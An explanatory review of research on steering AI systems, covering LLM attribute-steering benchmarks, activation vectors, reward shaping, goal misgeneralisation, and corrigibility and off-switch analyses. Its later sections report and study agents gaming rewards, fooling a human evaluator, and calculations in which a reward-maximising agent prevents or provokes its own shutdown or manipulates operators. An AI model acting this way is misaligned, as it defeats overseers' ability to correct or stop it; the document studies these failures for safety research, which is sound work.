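*Miscalibration* is the part of the error that lies along the requested change, whether the model did too little or too much. *Orthogonality*, the measure of side effects, is the part at right angles to it. Chang and colleagues divide the two by different lengths:

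miscalibration = ‖part of (z* − ẑ) along (z* − z₀)‖ / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖part of (z* − ẑ) at right angles to (z* − z₀)‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

The double bars stand for length. In the example, miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, since the model fell short by a quarter of the requested distance. The text moved about 0.36 in all, so orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.36, or about 0.55. Orthogonality ranges from 0, when all of the movement is along the requested line, to 1, when all of it is sideways.

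Because orthogonality is divided by the distance the text actually moved, a model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects, although its miscalibration is 1. Miscalibration and orthogonality can also both improve while the total error gets worse. With the same source and request, a small rewrite to (0.3, 0.6) has a miscalibration of 0.75, an orthogonality of 0.71 and a total error of 0.32. A larger rewrite to (0.55, 0.83) lowers miscalibration to 0.13 and orthogonality to 0.69, but raises the total error to 0.33.

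When a request names several attributes, orthogonality reflects errors in their proportions as well as side effects on other attributes. If the user wants difficulty up by 0.6 and formality up by 0.2, and the model raises both by 0.3, orthogonality is about 0.45, even though the model changed only what the user mentioned.

### Larger models still change too much else

In their main test, Chang and colleagues used fixed rules to measure four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty, for instance, depends on sentence length and syllables per word, while formality depends on the mix of nouns, pronouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They took 64 texts from sources such as news stories, Reddit posts and novels, and set 32 targets for each text. Unusual combinations, such as "more formal but shorter", counted as much as common ones. Each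 prompt named three attributes to change, with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The scoring used the same coarse steps, so that the vagueness of those words would not lower the model's score.

Across the sixteen models tested, larger size mainly reduced miscalibration. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality stayed high in all the models, and the lowest median was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B. At that value, the text moves slightly more sideways than along the requested line. The same model's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random.

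Since each request named three of the four attributes, some of that 0.718 must come from wrong proportions. A simpler comparison isolates the unrequested changes better. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read without mentioning formality, it tended to make them more formal as well. Difficulty and formality often go together in ordinary writing, although a text in short sentences can be formal. The model's steering error was 0.404 for requests that followed the usual pairing, such as harder and more formal, and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as harder and less formal. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test had the same difficulty.

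Chang and colleagues published their paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026, but the newest models they tested date from spring 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the systems people use in late 2026. Size reduced one kind of error much more than the other, which is a reason to measure the two separately in newer models too.

### Better prompts, more attempts and more training

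Chang and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. Better prompts mostly helped the model make the right amount of change. When the prompt included concrete advice, such as combining short sentences, and no longer forbade other changes, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Forbidding other changes reduced side effects somewhat, but orthogonality, which measures them, remained high with every prompt.

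Best-of-N sampling means generating N answers and keeping the best one. With four attempts, the median steering error of this small model fell to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Further attempts helped less, with each doubling, up to 128, lowering the error by at most 0.031. The model can evidently produce accurate rewrites but rarely does, so part of the steerability gap here is due to chance in sampling. The method also requires a way to score the drafts. In the experiment, a program scored them using the target's exact coordinates, which an ordinary user would not have.

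The third remedy was reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller steering error. The researchers used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request asked for a change in only one of them, so any change in the other was a side effect. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests about texts that were not in the training data.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
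|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

After training on the whole error, the model did better in one attempt than the original did in 128. Almost all of the gain came from lower miscalibration. The original model's miscalibration of 0.986 is about what it would have scored by returning every text unchanged, and it did so for 135 of the 1,024 requests. Those copies count as free of side effects, so they improve its orthogonality score. The copying stopped after training, so the small rise in orthogonality from 0.147 to 0.160 doesn't necessarily mean that the rewriting itself got worse. In the last row, where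 the reward covered only side effects, the model barely changed the other attribute but was further than ever from making the change the user wanted.

Chang and colleagues also conclude that training helped the model control the two attributes independently. They asked it to change both at once, and compared requests that followed the usual pairing with harder requests that went against it. The difference in orthogonality between the two groups shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, but mainly because orthogonality on the easier requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, perhaps partly because the copying had stopped. Orthogonality on the harder requests only fell from 0.330 to 0.317.

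It is also unclear how much of the improvement a reader would notice. In one example, the trained model made a text less formal by filling it with slang and adverbs. The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, and the reading difficulty calculated by formula rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6, though many readers would probably find the new version no harder. In a separate check, a language model judged whether original texts or their rewrites were harder to read, and its judgement matched the formula in about 73 per cent of cases.

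### Answering as a community would

STEER-BENCH, the Reddit benchmark by Chen and colleagues, scores models against an answer key because no formula exists for the outlook of vegans or people on a ketogenic diet. Its roughly 5,500 four-option questions cover 30 pairs of forums. The best of the thirteen models answered about 65 per cent correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

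The paper's abstract compares this with 81 per cent for human experts, which is misleading. The corresponding figure in the body of the paper is a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures chance-corrected agreement between the pooled answers of four annotators and the answer key, not the percentage they got right. The annotators also chose between two options, while the models had four. People may well do better than the models at this, but the benchmark doesn't show by how much.

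For most models, the most useful part of the prompt was a set of forum examples on the same topic as the question. Adding the forum's name helped further, particularly for the Llama and Qwen models. The two Claude models did best with the name alone, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these models' original training had already covered the forums. Within a family, larger models generally did better, though in many subject areas Qwen's performance levelled off or fell slightly between 32 and 72 billion parameters.

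Further training was mostly less effective than examples in the prompt. Accuracy for Qwen 2.5 14B was 60.7 per cent with examples and 56.5 per cent after training, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was 55.5 and 50.9 per cent. Only the smallest Llama model clearly benefited, going from 34.0 to 37.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues think that the 200 to 500 examples available for each forum were too few to train on. The prompt also contained a dozen examples on exactly the right topic, so the comparison doesn't show that training is less effective in general.

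Scores depended heavily on the subject. The top models scored above 70 per cent on diet, religion and self-improvement, where the forums have clear norms and state them often. All the models did worse on music and technology, where people differ in taste more than in principle. On abortion, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.2 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B only 28.1, hardly better than guessing. All these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which wrote the questions and the answer key, so models that resemble it may score higher.

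### From a general attitude to an exact word

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide each target into three levels of specificity. For example, the answer should be enthusiastic at the first level, express that enthusiasm by sounding celebratory at the second, and contain the word "hooray" at the third. They built 72 such targets covering personality, sentiment and features of language, and had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it hit the target, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any of the three is low.

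The table shows the combined score for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three subject areas in the paper's detailed results. The averages in the paper's text differ slightly. RePS is a steering vector trained on pairs of matching and non-matching answers.

| Method | General quality | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
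| DiffMean vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

A vector works about as well as an instruction for producing a general quality, but the DiffMean vector is almost useless for producing exact wording. Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering often damaged the answer without producing the required word. This may be because the program adds the same vector at every token, whereas a word such as "hooray" has to appear at one suitable place. That explanation would fit the uneven effect of prompts that Heyman and Vandeputte observed.

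Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, found a similar weakness in a much larger experiment. They combined 150 target concepts with 50 prompts, three small models, two kinds of steering vector and dozens of strengths, which produced 1.4 million answers. They used GPT-5-nano to classify the steering in each answer as too weak, successful or too strong. Between 11 and 23 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. The range was 7 to 15 per cent for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, 13 to 30 per cent for habits such as asking a clarifying question, and 13 to 27 per cent for personas and topics. These rates apparently include strengths that were far too low or too high, so an operator who tuned the strength would do better.

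Steering strength is hard to tune. As it increases, the success rate rises and then falls. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports the same pattern in how strongly a trait shows, across 50 behaviours. The best strength differs between concepts, and for one kind of vector it differed more than twentyfold between models. To find it, the operator normally has to generate complete answers at many strengths and check each one.

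Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens whether steering will prove too weak, successful or too strong. It compares the hidden states with and without the vector at several layers, up to the sixth token. They report its macro-F1 score, which gives the three outcomes equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored about 0.7 on concepts absent from its training, and around 0.8 on familiar concepts with DiffMean vectors. It recognised 87 to 93 per cent of the attempts that were too strong, but mistook 20 to 37 per cent of the successes for attempts that were too weak.

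Fan and colleagues used the classifier's predictions to test only the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt. This achieved about 98 per cent of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11 per cent as much text. An operator could also use the predictions to abandon an attempt after a few words if it seems likely to fail. However, the classifier predicts only whether the answer will be coherent and show the target concept, not whether anything else about the model's behaviour has changed.

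### Side effects of steering vectors

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found widespread side effects. These were often asymmetric, so that strengthening behaviour A could strengthen B while strengthening B weakened A. An operator who has tested how steering A affects B therefore can't assume that steering B will affect A in the same way. The paper also found that many of these effects could be forecast before the vector was applied, which would at least help a developer decide which side effects to test for.

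Yang and colleagues compared 23 steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, scoring side effects on language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability. None of the activation methods expressed the target concept more strongly than their standard prompting method without causing more side effects overall. Increasing the steering strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. When prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the target concept often still appeared, but the answers were less relevant and fluent.

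This seems to conflict with the results of Heyman and Vandeputte, who trained a form of activation steering to imitate the uneven effect of prompts. They report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, an established test. Yang and colleagues included two versions of it in their comparison and still found prompting better on balance. The results probably differ because AxBench measures side effects only on instruction following and fluency, while Yang and colleagues also tested knowledge, mathematics, bias and susceptibility to attacks. Activation steering is still useful when an operator needs a very strong effect and can tolerate the side effects.

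### From texts to actions

Language models respond best to requests for a direction or a recognisable manner, such as more formal, more enthusiastic, or in the voice of a community that states its norms openly. They can also usually include a particular word when plainly instructed to. They are much less reliable at matching a requested amount, changing one attribute while holding the others still, and producing combinations that rarely occur in ordinary writing. This helps explain why small models in the earlier experiments struggled with average word length, which depends on every word a model writes, whereas a request for "hooray" can be satisfied at a single point in the text.

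None of this is yet evidence about what an agent will do. Chang and colleagues tested single replies to single requests, and Xu and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out long conversations and tool use. Some of the remedies also don't carry over to agents. Generating 128 drafts and keeping the best one, for example, doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

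## Steering agents trained to maximise reward

An agent that plays a racing game or moves a robot arm usually can't be told in a prompt to behave differently. Its designers steer it mainly by choosing what to reward and which situations to train it in. When this goes wrong, the agent is often still very good at what it does, even though nobody wanted it to do that.

### Where a designer can intervene

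Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy to increase the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A designer can change the resulting behaviour in four places:

- *The reward function*: before training, the designer decides which events earn reward and how much.
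- *The training environments*: the designer chooses the mazes, game levels or robot positions in which the agent practises.
- *A goal input*: the designer can build the policy so that it receives a goal along with each observation, and an operator can then change the goal while the agent runs.
- *The finished network*: after training, someone can train it further or alter its activations.

Once training ends, most agents trained to maximise reward choose actions without using the reward function, so changing it doesn't affect their behaviour until training resumes. The exceptions are agents that plan as they run, by searching for actions that a reward function scores highly.

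### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, timing each loop to knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

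A few months later, in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they also rewarded steps along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. In one scheme, the arm received 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it.

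Some of these rewards backfired. In one case, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down. In another case, the arm didn't stack the brick, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

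The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite this experiment in an argument about AI risk and write that the agent learned to flip bricks instead of stacking them, but this happened only at one stage in the design of the reward. Popov and colleagues' final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials. The researchers could steer the agent through the reward function only because they could watch the arm, see the mistake and train again.

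Potential-based shaping is safer, and Krakovna and colleagues mention it as the exception to the rule that shaping can change which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The agent gains reward for progress and loses about as much for moving back. If γ is 1, the shaping rewards over a lap of the lagoon that ends where it began add up to zero.

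Designers can also let people judge the results instead of writing a formula, but the judges can be wrong too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluator. They also point out that a better training algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. A precise reward function therefore matters more as algorithms improve.

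### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different failure, in which the reward was right but the environment changed after training. In its keys-and-chests game, an agent moves through a maze collecting keys, uses up one key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

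| Experiment | What the designers wanted | What earned reward | What the agent did | Where steering failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Finish quickly | Hitting targets | Circled in a lagoon | Reward function |
| Lego, early version | Lift and stack the brick | A high bottom face | Flipped the brick | Reward function |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Opening chests | Collected surplus keys | Training environments |

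The agent's score distinguishes the two failures. When the reward is badly specified, the agent does the wrong thing and scores well. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent competently pursues a goal it learned in training but scores poorly, even though the reward function was correct from the start. Keys and chests is a mild case, because the agent still opens chests and loses reward mainly through delay.

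A platform game called CoinRun gives a clearer example. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They then made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to find the wall. In a maze version, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

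These goals are inferred from behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain the same movements. The exact goal matters less to a designer than the fact that the agent's behaviour in training fitted at least two goals and the difference appeared only afterwards.

### Choosing the levels that separate two goals

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

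*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99 of 100 levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99. If training reliably gets only within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well settle on this policy.

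The proposed remedy uses *regret*, which is the reward the best policy would earn on a level minus the reward this policy earns. A second program looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest and trains it on those. For the corner-seeking mouse, these are the levels where the cheese is not in the corner, on which its regret is 1, compared with an average of 0.01. If training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest achievable, the policy's reward falls at most ε short of the best policy's on any mixture of the available levels.

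In experiments on three games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two, including a version of keys and chests, until about 10 per cent of levels separated the two goals. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. The most advanced regret method performed well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. However, it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which designers of realistic tasks rarely have. When the program had to estimate that figure from the agent's own best scores, the method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. High scores are rare in levels with few chests, so the program had little basis for estimating how much reward the agent was missing.

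The guarantee also holds only if designers can train on the informative levels and the reward is correct on those levels. It would not have prevented the boat from circling in the lagoon, because the score rewarded circling.

### Giving the agent a goal as an input

A *goal-conditioned* policy takes a goal as an input. In each training episode, the designer picks a goal, inputs it to the network and rewards the agent only for reaching that goal. A warehouse robot trained this way on fifty shelves could go to shelf 12 or shelf 30 without retraining.

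A single reward function can depend on a goal that the operator supplies, so the operator can change the agent's behaviour by changing the goal. This holds even if, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim, a reward optimiser "only optimizes for the reward function it has".

The robot's response to its goal input can generalise badly. If a lamp lit up above the correct shelf in every training episode, the robot may have learned to follow the lamp and ignore the number. An operator also can't assume that the robot will respond to a kind of goal it never saw in training. "Stop where you are" works as a goal only if the network has learned how to respond to it, including halfway through a delivery. A switch outside the network doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

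### From imitation to preferences

Developers can also start with an agent that imitates human behaviour and then adjust it, much as they do with language models. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried this in the video game Bleeding Edge, where players start on a small island and leave by one of three jump pads. They wanted the agent to consistently choose one particular pad.

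The researchers first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, using only the images on the screen. It reached a pad in 56 per cent of attempts. Further training on 100 good examples for each of the three pads raised this to 89 per cent, with successes spread fairly evenly among the pads. The researchers then ranked recorded attempts by a rule that put the preferred pad first, any other pad second and no pad last, with faster attempts ahead of slower ones. They trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two attempts ranks higher, and used its scores for reinforcement learning. After training on about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted the ranking correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

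The researchers managed to steer the agent to the left pad, but steering it to the right pad, apparently an equally hard task, achieved only about 40 per cent success after a day of training. The problem came from the previous stage. The agent started from one of four places, two of them on the right-hand side of the island, but only 1 per cent of its successful trips to the right pad began from those two. In the half of episodes that started there, the agent hardly ever did what the researchers wanted to reward, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. After the researchers trained the agent to imitate the best-scoring fifth of the recorded attempts, it learned to go right within the same training budget.

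So even a correct reward may not steer an agent towards behaviour it almost never produces. The 300 good examples made the agent more competent but less varied, which made one of the desired outcomes harder to reach. The experiment used a task of about ten seconds and preferences generated by a program, so it doesn't show how well the method works for longer tasks or with inconsistent human judges.

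### When being stopped costs reward

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a job and 0 if somebody stops it. The probability that somebody will try to stop it is 0.5, and the agent can prevent this by giving up 1 unit of reward. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 if it doesn't interfere, and 10 − 1 = 9 if it does. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore prevent the stop, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival.

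An obvious fix is to reward the agent for being stopped. The table shows the value of each choice for three sizes of this reward, and assumes that the agent can also guarantee that it is stopped by giving up 1 unit of reward.

| Payment when stopped | Allow the stop | Prevent it | Cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 14 | 12 | 9 | 13 |

If the agent receives a reward of 10 for being stopped, it does best by leaving the decision alone. With a reward of 14, it does best by getting itself stopped. If it can't reach the switch, it may do something alarming so that its operators press it. In this example, any reward between 8 and 12 leaves the agent with no incentive to cause or prevent the stop, but the range depends on how much reward it loses by interfering. If it lost nothing, only a reward of exactly 10 would work.

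Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a general version of this. If the reward for shutting down is low enough, an agent that can give up some reward to make people less likely to press its shutdown button will do so. If the reward for shutting down is high enough, the agent will instead give up some reward to make them more likely to press it. They suggest setting the reward for shutting down equal to the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which means updating it whenever that amount changes. If the job in the example becomes worth 20 halfway through and the reward for shutting down stays at 10, allowing the stop is worth 15 and preventing it is worth 19.

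Armstrong (2010) had earlier proposed making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown. In *Utility indifference*, he imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. The AI would normally have reason to take control of the detonator or the person, and indifference is meant to remove that reason.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends giving agents a high reward for shutdown. It proposes building agents whose aim is to be shut down, because an agent that gained control of its own off button would then press it. One objection is that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious. That seems plausible when the agent can easily press the button itself, but less so when causing harm is the quickest way to get someone else to press it.

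### Corrigibility asks for more than indifference

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too. They require an agent with a shutdown button to stop when someone presses it, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise do its job. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all these requirements.

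An agent that is indifferent to being stopped does not meet this definition. It gains the same either way, so it has no reason to sabotage the stop button or to repair it. If a wire comes loose, the agent may carry on working without fixing it.

Soares and colleagues prefer to remove an agent's incentive to resist correction rather than penalise each kind of resistance. They argue that a penalised agent would still gain by avoiding correction, so it would search for methods the designer had not penalised.

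They also say that simple agents are easy to switch off. The boat could not stop a programmer from ending the game, because none of its actions affected that decision. The conflict arises only when an agent can influence whether people stop it and can work out that doing so would increase its reward.

### Learning from interruptions

A less capable agent might still learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error. Suppose an operator often turns a robot back when it enters a certain corridor. If the robot learns that entering the corridor usually leads to less reward, it may start taking another route where nobody intervenes. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2016 that agents should be *safely interruptible*, which roughly means that interruptions during learning should not change the policy the agent eventually learns.

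Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that actually followed

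Suppose entering the corridor earns no immediate reward, continuing is worth 10, turning back is worth 0, and γ is 1. An operator turns the robot back half the time. Q-learning still values entering the corridor at 10, because its target uses the best next action rather than the one the operator imposed. Sarsa's estimate averages 5. If another route is worth 7, the Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor and the Sarsa robot learns to avoid it.

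Q-learning therefore qualifies, as long as the interruptions leave the agent enough chances to try every action. Sarsa doesn't qualify in its usual form, but a designer can change its target to leave out the imposed actions. Methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it received, as in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues and Jelley and colleagues, have the same weakness as Sarsa unless the designer corrects for interruptions.

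The argument also assumes that an interruption only replaces the agent's action. If the operator instead picks the robot up and carries it to another room, the corridor does lead somewhere else, and Q-learning will take that into account. Safe interruptibility covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, so it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid interruption in an agent that already understands the button and can plan around it.

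### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows the value of U allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by keeping the switch working, because the human's decision depends on the value of U, which the robot doesn't know.

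This result requires the robot to aim for the human's benefit rather than a reward of its own, to be unsure what would benefit the human, and to treat the human's decision as evidence about that. It also requires the human to choose well, and this simple version assumes that waiting has no downside.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. A robot that was certain the action was worth +10 would not wait if there were any chance of human error, since waiting would then be worth only 10(1 − e). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is sometimes right not to wait. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But the same reasoning leads a robot that is wrongly certain to override a competent adult.

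Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty about goals is not enough for corrigibility. They imagine an agent that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent would try to find out whether stimulants work better than opiates, but would still resist if people tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging them. It is unsure how to produce satisfaction but does not doubt that satisfaction is the right goal, which was the designers' mistake. The off-switch result therefore depends on the robot being uncertain whether it has the right goal.

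Later papers relax the assumptions about belief and error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It describes the distributions in the original paper as typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates preferences to the robot, which uses them to estimate what the human values. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain, and even then it may not. The paper concludes that designers should avoid machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. It assumes that the human and robot start with the same beliefs about the human's preferences, which it acknowledges is unlikely in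 practice.

### Does reward become the agent's goal?

The calculations about payments and switches assume an agent that compares outcomes by their value, but training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that reward can shape a policy without becoming its goal. During training, the reward determines which parameters change and by how much. The network often doesn't receive the reward as an input, and after training it may repeat whatever behaviour the reward strengthened.

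The keys-and-chests experiment supports part of this, because an agent rewarded only for opening chests ended up collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues conclude that training a model on an objective can't guarantee that it will pursue that objective rather than a substitute. Their CoinRun agent is harder still to describe as pursuing reward. It consisted of a policy and a critic, a separate network that estimated future reward to guide training. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall, but the policy ran through the wall whenever it could. The boat is less informative, since it would circle in the lagoon whether the agent was pursuing points or had merely learned a habit that earned them.

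If Turner is right, writing a reward of 10 for being stopped into the reward function affects behaviour only if the agent experiences stops during training or plans with the reward function as it runs. An agent that had never encountered a stop would have no learned habit of either preventing or allowing one.

The argument doesn't remove the shutdown problem. An agent that had come to pursue keys, and could plan well enough, would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would collect fewer keys afterwards. But the designer is less able to predict the agent's goal from the reward function, so extra reward meant to compensate the agent for shutdown may not do so if the agent values something else.

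It also makes steering the finished network itself more important. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Turner and others studied a maze-solving network of the kind that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They found activations that tracked the position of the cheese, and by changing these they could partly redirect the mouse to places they chose, without retraining the network or writing a new reward. This partial control counts as steerability, but an operator could not rely on it to send the mouse to a particular square or to make it stop. Finding the right activations also took research, even though the network was small and its task simple. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose avoiding that search by using language agents, which store their goals as text that people can read and rewrite.

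## Steering agents built around a language model

A language agent stores its goal as text, so an operator can change the goal by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. The edit takes effect only if the scaffold includes the new sentence in the right prompts and the model acts on it.

### How the Smallville agents work

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, describe 25 language agents living in Smallville, a simulated town that resembles the video game The Sims. The model behind them was gpt3.5-turbo, which retained nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold therefore kept each agent's history in a *memory stream*, a list of dated sentences in English. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job, character and relationships, which the scaffold split into separate memories. After that, the scaffold ran the same loop throughout the simulated day:

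- *Observation*: the scaffold adds a sentence to the memory stream for each thing the agent can see, such as an empty refrigerator.
- *Retrieval*: the scaffold picks the memories that seem most useful at that moment and puts them in the prompt.
- *Reflection*: two or three times a day, the model lists broad questions that the agent's 100 latest memories could answer, and then draws conclusions from the memories that bear on them. One conclusion was that a student named Klaus was dedicated to his research. The scaffold stores these conclusions as new memories.
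- *Planning*: the model outlines the day in five to eight parts and breaks them down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan also goes into the memory stream.
- *Action*: the model writes a sentence describing what the agent is doing now, and ordinary code moves the character. When the agent observes something new, the scaffold asks the model whether the agent should react. If so, the model rewrites the rest of the plan.

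Without a plan, the model would have Klaus eat lunch at noon, at 12.30 and again at one, because each lunch seems reasonable at the time.

People could steer the agents by writing their starting memories or changing their surroundings. For example, if a user declared that a stove was burning, the agent would turn it off. Users could also speak to an agent as its "inner voice", which made the model more likely to treat the message as an order. When a user did this to tell an agent named John to run for election against another agent, Sam, John entered the race and told his family.

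In the best-known run, Park and colleagues gave an agent named Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café. Over two simulated days, she invited guests and decorated the room. Twelve other agents heard about the party and five came. One sentence steered several agents for two days, which would be very hard to do by designing a reward function.

When Park and colleagues interviewed the 25 agents in Smallville after two days, eight knew that Sam was running in the election. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini seem to exaggerate the effect when they say that everyone there was talking about his chances by the end of a day.

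### What happens to an edited goal

Suppose an operator changes the sentence stating Isabella's goal from holding a party to holding a chess evening. If the edit comes before the simulation starts, every later plan can build on it. If it comes the day before the event, the memory stream already contains conversations about the party, conclusions drawn from them and a plan to decorate the café. Changing one sentence leaves all of these in place, and the model may go on planning a party. The other agents also still have their invitations.

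The new sentence then has to get into the prompt. The scaffold ranks memories by a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Recency falls by 0.5 per cent for every simulated hour since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. Importance is the model's rating of how much an event matters, with brushing teeth at the bottom of the scale and a break-up at the top. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.

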